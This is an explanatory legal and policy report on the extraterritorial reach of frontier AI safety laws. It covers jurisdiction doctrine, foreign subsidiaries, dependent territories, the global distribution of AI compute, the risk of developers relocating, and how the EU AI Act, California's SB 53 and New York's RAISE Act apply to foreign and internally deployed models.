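# How far AI safety obligations reach abroad: overseas subsidiaries, foreign data centres and dependent territories

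## What decides whether a safety duty applies abroad?

Frontier AI duties are legal obligations on the companies that develop, run or host the most capable general-purpose AI models. A state that imposes them has to decide how far they reach, because a developer may have its headquarters in one country, employ researchers through a subsidiary (a separate company it controls) in another, and train its models on rented computers in a third. Lawyers call a rule extraterritorial when it applies to people, places or conduct outside the state that made it. Such rules are common in other fields. For example, American companies may not bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world, and many states apply their competition law to foreign cartels.

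A safety law may require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems, before the model goes into use. It may also require the developer to report serious incidents to an authority, guard the trained model against theft, and open its records and sites to outside auditors. A law can also forbid certain kinds of training. The AI laws now in force differ in which of these duties they impose and on whom. The duties also differ in where someone has to carry them out. Staff at head office can report an incident that happened on another continent, but an auditor examining the machines needs physical access to them, and a ban on training depends on someone being able to stop the computers.

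### Making rules, judging cases and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to someone, mostly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance. These definitions come from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a summary of the law published in 2018 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. The Restatement is not binding and gives an American view. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (2021), the Utrecht law professor Cedric Ryngaert finds parts of it parochial but thinks it may still prove influential abroad.

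The powers are kept apart because different rules govern them. The classic authority is a case that began in August 1926, when the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish steamer Boz-Kourt on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, France objected, and the dispute went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The 1927 judgment, excerpted in H2O's online casebook *International Law and U.S. Foreign Relations Law*, held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. It also held that a state has wide discretion, inside its own borders, to apply its laws and its courts to events elsewhere, so Turkey could try the officer.

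The generous rule has lost most of its support. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that it now meets near-universal disapproval, and treaties since 1952 have reversed its result for collisions at sea. States today usually point to some recognised link between themselves and the conduct they regulate. The strict rule is still much more widely accepted. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes enforcement on foreign soil as generally "off-limits", but notes that the rule has come under pressure in cyberspace.

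A legislature can order safety tests at a laboratory in another country, and its courts can fine the company if it has money or managers within their jurisdiction. But its inspectors cannot enter the laboratory without permission, and criminal investigators face the same limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) explains that American investigations abroad need the acquiescence, consent or preferably help of the host country's authorities, for both practical and diplomatic reasons.

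### The connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a person, site or act to a state's law. Section 407 of the Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates, and the sections after it describe the usual kinds. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a law journal article, quotes several of those sections.

Territory is the simplest basis for applying a duty. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders, so the country where a data centre stands can always make rules for it. It is harder to say how slight a link to the territory can be. Ryngaert cites an American court that found a territorial link because emails had passed through a server in the United States, and others that found one because a payment had cleared through an American bank. He considers such links problematic because the people concerned could hardly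 have foreseen which country's law would apply. Other governments seem to have protested very little.

States with large markets also use territory by setting conditions for entering those markets. The European Union requires companies, wherever they are based, to follow its data protection rules if they want access to its market. Formally, the EU is regulating what happens at home, but a company may have to change how it works everywhere to comply. An AI model becomes linked to a market in this way when someone offers it to customers there.

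Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its territory. The standard example is competition law. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from Transnational Litigation Blog, quotes the U.S. Supreme Court as applying the main American antitrust statute to foreign conduct "that was meant to produce and did in fact produce" a substantial effect in the United States. The principle is harder to apply to a duty to test a model, which is meant to prevent harmful effects, than to a cartel, whose effect on prices economists can measure afterwards. The Restatement's wording leaves open whether a serious risk of harm counts as an "effect", so a state that relied on this factor alone would probably have to argue that it does.

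The nationality principle lets a state regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. The American ban on foreign bribery works this way, covering citizens, residents, and businesses that have their principal place of business in the United States or are organised under American law. Ryngaert notes that several European states have used the same principle to make their companies look into human rights and environmental risks along their global supply chains. These laws have met little protest. He thinks this is partly because most states share the values behind them, and partly because host states expect a company's home state to take some responsibility for it.

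Finally, a state may protect itself. Section 412, which H2O's *United States v. Campbell* reproduces, covers certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other fundamental interests. Its examples include espionage, some acts of terrorism and counterfeiting the currency. International law does little to limit what a state may call a security threat, Ryngaert observes, and most observers would let administrative rules as well as criminal law rest on this principle. A government that regards advanced AI as a security matter might be tempted to use it. But a laboratory that trains a model carelessly is not directing anything against anyone, so the fit is poor except for cases like the theft of a model by foreign agents. (The Restatement has two further grounds, harm to a state's nationals abroad and universal jurisdiction over crimes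 such as piracy and genocide. Neither has much bearing on testing or reporting duties.)

Several states often have a valid claim to regulate the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking those claims. The previous Restatement (1987) required states to weigh their interests against those of other states and to hold back where regulating would be unreasonable. The current one dropped this as a rule of international law because its drafters did not find that states behaved that way. Ryngaert agrees with them about the practice but argues that general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention still restrain states in some of the same ways. A company can therefore owe duties to two or three states at once. If those duties conflict, its best hope is usually an exemption in one of the statutes.

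### What a court does with a silent statute

Even where international law permits a state to regulate conduct abroad, a particular statute may not do so. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts read a federal statute as covering only the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. A court first looks for that indication in the statute's text, context, history and structure. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's "focus", or main concern, and checks whether the case is domestic in that respect. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case, the Supreme Court decided that the focus was the sale of the securities, not the deceit, so what mattered was whether the sale took place in the United States. In *Abitron v. Hectronic* (2023), a five-to-four majority added that conduct relevant to the focus must take place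 in the country.

An American federal statute that required "developers" to test their models, without specifying where the duty applied, would therefore probably apply only within the United States. Congress can extend a law abroad through explicit drafting, as it did in 1991 when it amended Title VII, the employment discrimination law, to cover American citizens working abroad. The amendment excludes foreign employers that no American company controls. It also includes a foreign-law defence, which exempts a company that could comply only by breaking the law of the country where the employee works.

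The presumption applies only to federal statutes. Each US state has its own rules for interpreting its laws. Some states have a similar presumption and others have rejected one, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog.

### Why a subsidiary counts as foreign

Nationality is a difficult basis for regulating a multinational AI developer, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person and can have a different nationality from its parent. The leading international case concerned Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that did business in Spain and, according to Belgium, had largely Belgian shareholders. Spanish courts declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected Belgium's claim. The judges reasoned that even if a company is only a means for its owners to make money, it has an independent existence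 for as long as it exists, and a wrong done to the company does not violate the owners' own rights. The right to protect the company belonged to Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office.

The case settles only which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate it. But domestic law also treats affiliated companies as separate. In *Agency for Int'l Development v. Alliance for Open Society Int'l, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the free-speech rights of American charities to their closely linked foreign affiliates, partly because separately incorporated organisations are separate legal units with their own rights and obligations. By the same logic, a parent company's duty does not pass to its subsidiary unless the legislature extends it.

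There are two ways round the separation. First, courts sometimes disregard the separate company, or "lift the corporate veil", and the judges in the Barcelona Traction case listed the evasion of legal obligations among the accepted reasons. That might catch a developer that set up a foreign shell purely to escape a testing duty, but it would be harder to use against a real laboratory with its own staff and managers. Second, the statute can name control as a connecting factor and so treat foreign subsidiaries of domestic parents as if they were domestic. The United States does this in some of its sanctions rules. Ryngaert reports that other governments have protested, and the United States has not withdrawn the practice.

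### Dependent territories and defaults

A dependent territory is under a state's sovereignty or control but has its own government or legal system and is not fully part of that state. Examples include Gibraltar and the British Virgin Islands (Britain), Greenland (Denmark), Guam (the United States) and French Polynesia (France). Curaçao, a self-governing country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, has a similar status.

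Dependent territories can be foreign for one purpose and domestic for another, and it is sometimes unclear which. A federal appeals court in New York once held that a company from Hong Kong, then a British territory, had no nationality that would let it sue an American in federal court, because Hong Kong was not an independent state and British law did not treat the company as British. The same court later applied that reasoning to a company from the British Virgin Islands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Chase Manhattan Bank v. Traffic Stream*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *JPMorgan Chase Bank v. Traffic Stream (BVI) Infrastructure Ltd* (2002), holding that such a company does belong to a foreign state for this purpose. An AI statute that refers only to "companies of this state" could lead to similar disputes.

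Whoever drafts the statute also has to choose a default, meaning what happens if nobody takes any further step. There are three main designs:

- With automatic cover, the duty applies to every subsidiary, site or territory of the kind described, apart from any that the statute itself leaves out.
- With automatic cover and an opt-out, it applies in the same way, but someone can later take a place or company out. That might be the territory's government, or a regulator who is satisfied that local law does the job.
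- With opt-in cover, it applies only after a declaration, an order or consent.

British statutes often use the opt-in design for territories, through a permissive extent clause that lets the government extend the act later by order. Treaties may contain a territorial application clause, and treaty law supplies a default where they do not. The designs also work for companies, since a regulator could designate foreign subsidiaries one by one, or a parent could enrol them voluntarily. If officials are slow, a place under the opt-in design stays outside the duty, while under automatic cover the duty applies in law from the first day, possibly with nobody there able to enforce it.

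### A fictional company

Suppose Castor is an AI developer incorporated and headquartered in state A. It owns Castor Research, a company incorporated in state B, whose staff design a new model. Castor Research trains the model in a data centre in state C, on computers rented from the site's operator, a local company. Castor itself owns a second data centre in D, a dependent territory of A, and the finished model runs there. For nine months, only the group's employees use the model, to write software and plan experiments (internal deployment). Then Castor starts selling access to customers in state E. Here is whom each state could bind if it had only one connecting factor.

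| Connecting factor | State A | The other places |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Castor, for what happens at head office; the site in D only if A's law extends there | B: the research staff's work. C: the operator and the training. D: the second data centre, under D's own laws |
| Nationality, by incorporation | Castor wherever it acts, including in D, but not Castor Research | B: Castor Research, even for training in C. C: the operator |
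| Control | Castor and Castor Research, including the training in C | None, since the group's parent is in A |
| Market | Nobody, since Castor has no customers in A | E: Castor, from the first sale |
| Effects | Anyone whose conduct has a substantial effect in A | The same test for each state |
| Protection of the state | Anyone whose conduct is directed against A's security | The same test for each state |

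During the nine months of internal use, E has no market link, although the model may already be as capable as it will be when it goes on sale. If A relies on nationality, it can regulate Castor's decisions but has no direct authority over the company that does the training. A could instead order Castor to make sure that its subsidiaries test their models, because it clearly may regulate Castor. B could also regulate its own company's training in C, if it had a law on the subject and chose to apply it there.

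If the operator in C came from A, its nationality would give A a second link to the same building. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such operators jurisdictional "hooks" into data centres abroad, which governments could use to keep records of computer use or check what AI companies claim about it. The paper also warns that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a government control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A could fine Castor at home for refusing to hand over records from C, but it would need C's permission to send an inspector there.

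Most outsiders regard D as A's own territory, so the obstacle to applying the duty there is more likely to lie in constitutional law than in international law. If A's statute extends to D only by ministerial order and no minister has signed one, a duty that attaches to sites does not apply to the data centre in D, and Castor can run the model there under whatever rules D's own legislature has made.

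## How much frontier AI work happens outside a developer's home state, and could more of it move?

Few real developers are as scattered as Castor. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the developers that probably had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. All five are, or belong to, American companies, and most of the world's AI chips are also in the United States. Chinese developers are the main exception, because they rent a lot of their computing power abroad.

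### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share has grown from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures relayed by Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

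A chip's location does not show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but warned that customers can use many of these machines remotely.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (the usual measure of computing power, based on a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

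AI developers often don't own the data centres they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a duty that applied only to sites developers own would miss most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. A duty on every large data centre would therefore cover a lot of computing unrelated to frontier development.

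### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to count these projects. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. For each country, they put the same question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found. When the results were unclear, they searched by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used investment as a proxy for computing power.

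| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. The main weakness in the data is the last row, where the operators are unidentified. If none of them were American, the American share of investment would stay at 48%, and if all of them were, it would be 84%. Among investment with a known operator, the share is about 75%. The search question also referred to "sovereign" computing projects, so the study may have missed ordinary commercial sites, which American companies are probably more likely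 to run. Public information about projects in China is poor.

American and Chinese operators rarely work in the same country. Among investments with a known American or Chinese operator, 26 countries had only American ones, eight had only Chinese ones, and five had both (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia). A host government that wants American or Chinese help in supervising an operator can therefore usually ask only one of the two governments.

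Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They conclude that the American government might have some legal claim over 76% of the total, or up to 80% for AI data centres. Epoch's newer figures would push this up a little. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, 10% is in China, and American companies run 56% of the other 18%, the total comes to about 82%. (This mixes chip counts with investment figures, so it is only a rough guide.)

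The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and the distribution of data centres has changed since then. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data centre capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the business magazine Caijing carried by Wallstreetcn.

### Laboratories and sites abroad

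Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a frontier laboratory based outside its parent's home state. Google bought the London company in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. The combined laboratory is headquartered in London, with large teams in California. It uses Google's computers, but Google rents out many of them or uses them for other work, and Epoch AI is very unsure how much capacity is left for DeepMind. Outsiders generally can't tell which country Google trained a given model in. Britain is therefore in roughly the same position as state B in the Castor example, because it has the research staff but not necessarily the training.

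American companies are also building abroad, often without making clear what the sites are for. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. It stressed how many people live within 2,000 miles, which suggests that the site is meant more for serving users than for training, though the same chips can do both. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have pledged billions of dollars for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* suggests that the two countries hope to supply neighbours such as Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Developers rarely disclose even which chips they have, so any estimate of how much capacity in each country goes to training and how much to serving users would be guesswork.

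The evidence is better for Chinese developers. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but until a new rule in November 2026 they generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries, though companies on American blacklists needed a licence. People in the data centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese firms train models abroad, where the powerful chips are, and serve users from data centres at home. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had trained on a cluster in Thailand.

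Not every deal fits that pattern. Moonshot also held talks about renting capacity in Europe, mainly to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms, and its customers include ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Moonshot wanted one Indonesian cluster enough to agree to pay about half the price upfront, where 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

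Estimates of the total are shaky. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which 1 million, or more than a fifth, are rented abroad. It forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million for the end of 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. The institute was also urging Washington to tighten the rules on renting, so its forecast probably predates the November rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much smaller total of about 2.8 million, including rented chips. It describes that figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten and lists remote access and smuggling as the two biggest unknowns.

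Data centres are planned in some dependent territories, but there is little sign of frontier work there yet. The largest would be near Kangerlussuaq in Greenland. Its promoter, Drew Horn, a former aide to Vice President Mike Pence, says investors have committed to half the cost of the first and last phases, according to Mint's *As Trump eyes Greenland, former aide pushes for billion-dollar AI data center*. At full size it would draw 1.5 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the data centres now running in the United Kingdom (about 1.76 gigawatts). Világgazdaság's *Donald Trump első elnöki ciklusának egyik volt tisztviselője több milliárd dolláros adatközpontprojektet* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the project still lacked the Greenland government's permits for the site and for the barges that would bring its fuel, and that the identities of most of the companies involved were secret. Pelagos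 Data Centres announced a smaller project in Gibraltar in 2025. It is unclear whether anyone plans something similar in the Isle of Man or Puerto Rico.

| Place and user | Size | Training or serving users | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi: OpenAI | 1 gigawatt | Probably serving | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Thailand: Moonshot | Not known | Training, according to Kratsios | Alleged in July 2026 | Wallstreetcn |
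| Indonesia: Tencent, through Nscale | 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Not known | Reported in December 2026 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Indonesia: Moonshot | $150 million contract for Nvidia B300 chips | Not known | Moonshot reportedly withdrew in November 2026 | The Jakarta Post |
| Europe: Moonshot | 8,000 chips or more | Mainly serving | Talks | Tom's Hardware |
| Greenland: no known user | 300 megawatts by mid-2027, 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2028 | Not known | Permits pending in January 2026 | Mint, Világgazdaság |
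| Gibraltar: no known user | 250 megawatts | Not known | Announced in 2025 | Pelagos's announcement |

### Would developers leave to escape a duty?

A common objection to safety duties is that developers would take their work somewhere else. China's experience shows that computing can move quickly when the rules give companies a reason. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, attributes the enormous scale of South-East Asia's data centres to Chinese demand, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that in November 2026 some Chinese companies contacted operators abroad to reserve capacity because they feared that Washington was about to restrict renting it.

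After the new rule came out, the move abroad began to reverse. Moonshot reportedly gave up its Indonesian cluster. Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) predicts less data centre construction there as a result.

But these companies went abroad because they could not legally get the chips they wanted at home and the domestic alternative was much worse, not to escape a safety duty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Chinese government added to the shortage by blocking imports of the Nvidia H200, which the US government had agreed to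 allow. A duty to test a model or report incidents should give developers less reason to leave, because it makes work at home somewhat more expensive or slower but does not prevent it. A ban on certain kinds of training would be closer to the Chinese case, because a developer determined to do that training could not lawfully do it at home.

An American developer would also have trouble finding somewhere abroad to move a large training site. Computer Weekly reports that if companies build everything now planned, the United States will have about 102 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, more than three times what it has today. Malaysia would have 4.87 gigawatts and Indonesia 2.1, though both are growing faster in percentage terms. Building abroad also carries risks. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, 12% of projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks,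 including 30% of those in Malaysia. War is another risk. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chip type they could identify used American-designed chips. A developer that left the United States to avoid an American duty would probably still depend on American export policy for its hardware, as Moonshot found in Indonesia.

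Renting computers makes it easier to move training abroad. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep its offices and managers where they are and ask a cloud supplier to run one training job in another country, provided the supplier had enough capacity there. This seems the most plausible way for a developer to avoid a duty that depends on where the computers are, but it would not avoid a duty that applies to the developer wherever it trains.

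Moving the company is harder, but it happens. Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year. Despite the move, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. Manus was easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it built its product on other companies' models and had no large training operation.

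Staff probably tie a developer to a place more strongly than its legal address does. Google has owned DeepMind for more than a decade and has kept the laboratory in London, presumably because many of its researchers want to live there. Moving would also achieve less if the developer kept selling to the same countries, because it would keep its market link to them.

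## Which developers and models do the AI laws now in force reach?

A developer that moved its training abroad but kept its European customers would still have to follow the EU's AI Act, because the Act's duties for large models begin when someone supplies the model to the European market. Whether South Korean and Chinese law applies also depends on the market or the users. California's SB 53 instead applies to whoever trains a very large model, and its definitions don't specify where the training takes place. The difference matters most for a model that a company uses only internally, because it may never reach any market.

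### How the EU rules apply to a foreign developer

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules.

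Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give examples, including a download, a cloud service and a chatbot on a website. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials will base enforcement on the guidelines.

Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document how they developed the model, though some open-source developers are exempt. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026, although models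 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the guidelines, if company B develops a model for company A and A puts it on the market, A is the provider. A parent company that sells a model trained by its foreign subsidiary therefore owes the provider's duties itself, including the duty to document the subsidiary's training, even if the EU has no authority over the subsidiary.

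A developer could also try to stay out of the EU by selling only to customers outside the EU who build products on its model. If one of those customers then sells its product in the EU, the European Commission treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the customer becomes the provider and owes duties about a training run that it did not carry out and may know little about.

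A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it supplies a model. Some open-source developers are exempt from this too, but neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. (EU law generally does not apply in overseas territories such as Greenland, so a first sale there would probably not trigger any of this.)

A provider's obligations before it sells anything are less clear. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, and under the guidelines they should estimate the computing power before the main training run begins. A Texas company that plans to sell in Europe could therefore have to notify the Commission before it has trained anything, while a company with no such plans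 would have no obligations for an identical run.

### Using the output in the EU

Article 2(1)(c) of the Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems (the working products that contain AI models) if the system's output is used in the EU. According to Recital 22, this rule is meant to stop European companies from avoiding the Act by sending data to a contractor abroad, who processes it with an AI system that never enters the EU and sends back the results.

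The Act's wording could apply to a company's own subsidiary. Lawyers writing on Mondaq consider a European parent whose Chinese subsidiary uses a Chinese chatbot to write reports or recommendations. If the parent relies on that output in decisions that affect its employees or customers in the EU, the subsidiary may come under the Act. The lawyers are not very worried, because most of the Act's duties for AI systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment.

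The output rule probably adds little to the regulation of frontier developers, because it applies to AI systems, while the duties to evaluate a frontier model and report incidents apply to providers of general-purpose models. Recital 22 also refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which is narrower than the wording of the article. Courts have not yet decided how much this difference matters.

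### A model that stays inside the company

If a developer trains a model abroad and lets only its own staff use it, the guidelines still count the model as placed on the market when it supports certain internal processes. These are processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If the model writes much of the software for a service its developer sells in Europe, someone could argue that it is essential to the service. The developer would probably reply that its engineers could write the software without it.

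Recital 97 leaves unclear whether the duties apply to models with systemic risk that a company uses only internally. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect anyone's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the internal exception does not cover these models, or only that they get no special treatment once the Act applies to them.

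Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the question open but argues for wide cover. The organisation, which studies AI risks, offers four readings of Article 2 that could include internal use:

- The developer puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
- It makes a system available for business use on the EU market, including in its own business.
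- It has a base or staff in the EU who use the system.
- It runs the system abroad and sends the output to people in the EU, such as its own staff.

One objection is that Article 2 refers to putting AI systems, but not models, into service. Apollo Research replies that companies normally build a model into a system before their staff use it, and that under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market.

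The reply is reasonable for a developer with an office in Paris or Dublin. It is much weaker for a model that staff use only in San Francisco or Beijing, because the Act's definition of deploying a system for one's own use requires that use to be in the Union. All four readings need some link to the EU, so the Act almost certainly does not apply if nobody there uses the model or its output and the company's European products do not depend on it.

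A developer could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this narrowly, using EU chemicals law as a guide to distinguish laboratory-scale science from research meant to improve a product. On that reading, a company that used an internal model to help build its next commercial model would not be exempt. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) are less confident in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, noting that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research and that one team may do both research and product work. Chemicals law is a weak guide to what counts as research in AI, so the exemption could turn out wider than Apollo Research expects.

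### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The definitions do not require an office, a customer or a data centre in California.

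California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering their frontier models, according to a summary on the CalMatters website. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

SB 53 also explicitly covers internal deployment, which the EU left to interpretation. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and send summaries of those assessments to the state. A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by delaying a release.

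On its face, SB 53 also covers a foreign subsidiary that trains a frontier model, because the subsidiary is a "person" that has trained one. The group's revenue can make the subsidiary a large developer even if it has none of its own. The parent may also be a frontier developer if it started the training, and ordering a subsidiary to train a model could well count as starting it. But the law uses the word "affiliates" only to measure the group's size, so an affiliate that trains nothing does not owe the duties just because it belongs to the group.

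California's courts may read the law more narrowly, because they presume that a state statute does not govern events outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), employees of the software company Oracle sought overtime pay for work in other states, partly under California's unfair competition law. Oracle had decided, mainly in California, not to treat them as entitled to overtime. The California Supreme Court rejected the unfair competition claim for this work because the decision was not unlawful in itself. Only failing to pay for the work could break the law, so making the decision in California was not enough for California law to apply.

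The case could help a developer that trains abroad, but SB 53 regulates different activities. A company publishes its safety framework and reports its risk assessments from its head office. If that office is in California, failing to do so would normally be a violation in California, even when the model is in Norway. The law would be harder to apply to a foreign subsidiary with no business in the state.

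New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more explicit about its link to the state. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Under that wording, the law covers a model trained in Norway once someone deploys it in New York, but not while the company uses it only in Norway. The bill originally identified large developers by their spending on training, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul moved the law towards California's $500 million revenue test.

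Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, and its courts also hesitate to apply state law elsewhere. They generally ask whether the relevant events took place mainly in Illinois. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google argued that the state's biometric privacy law did not apply because it had processed the data on remote servers. The federal court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. A model trained abroad with no users in Illinois would have far weaker links to the state.

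The US Constitution also limits state laws. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states and with other countries, and courts have inferred from it that states may not unduly burden that trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it affects conduct elsewhere. But it distinguished the California law from one that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

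The decision helps a state that makes safety tests a condition of selling a model there, but it is much less help to a state that tries to regulate a foreign developer with no local business.

A state law can also fail if it interferes with federal foreign policy. California once required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's diplomacy on those claims. A developer might raise the same objection to a state demand for records from a foreign AI laboratory if the federal government had an agreement with the host country about such records, but the precedent is less useful without one.

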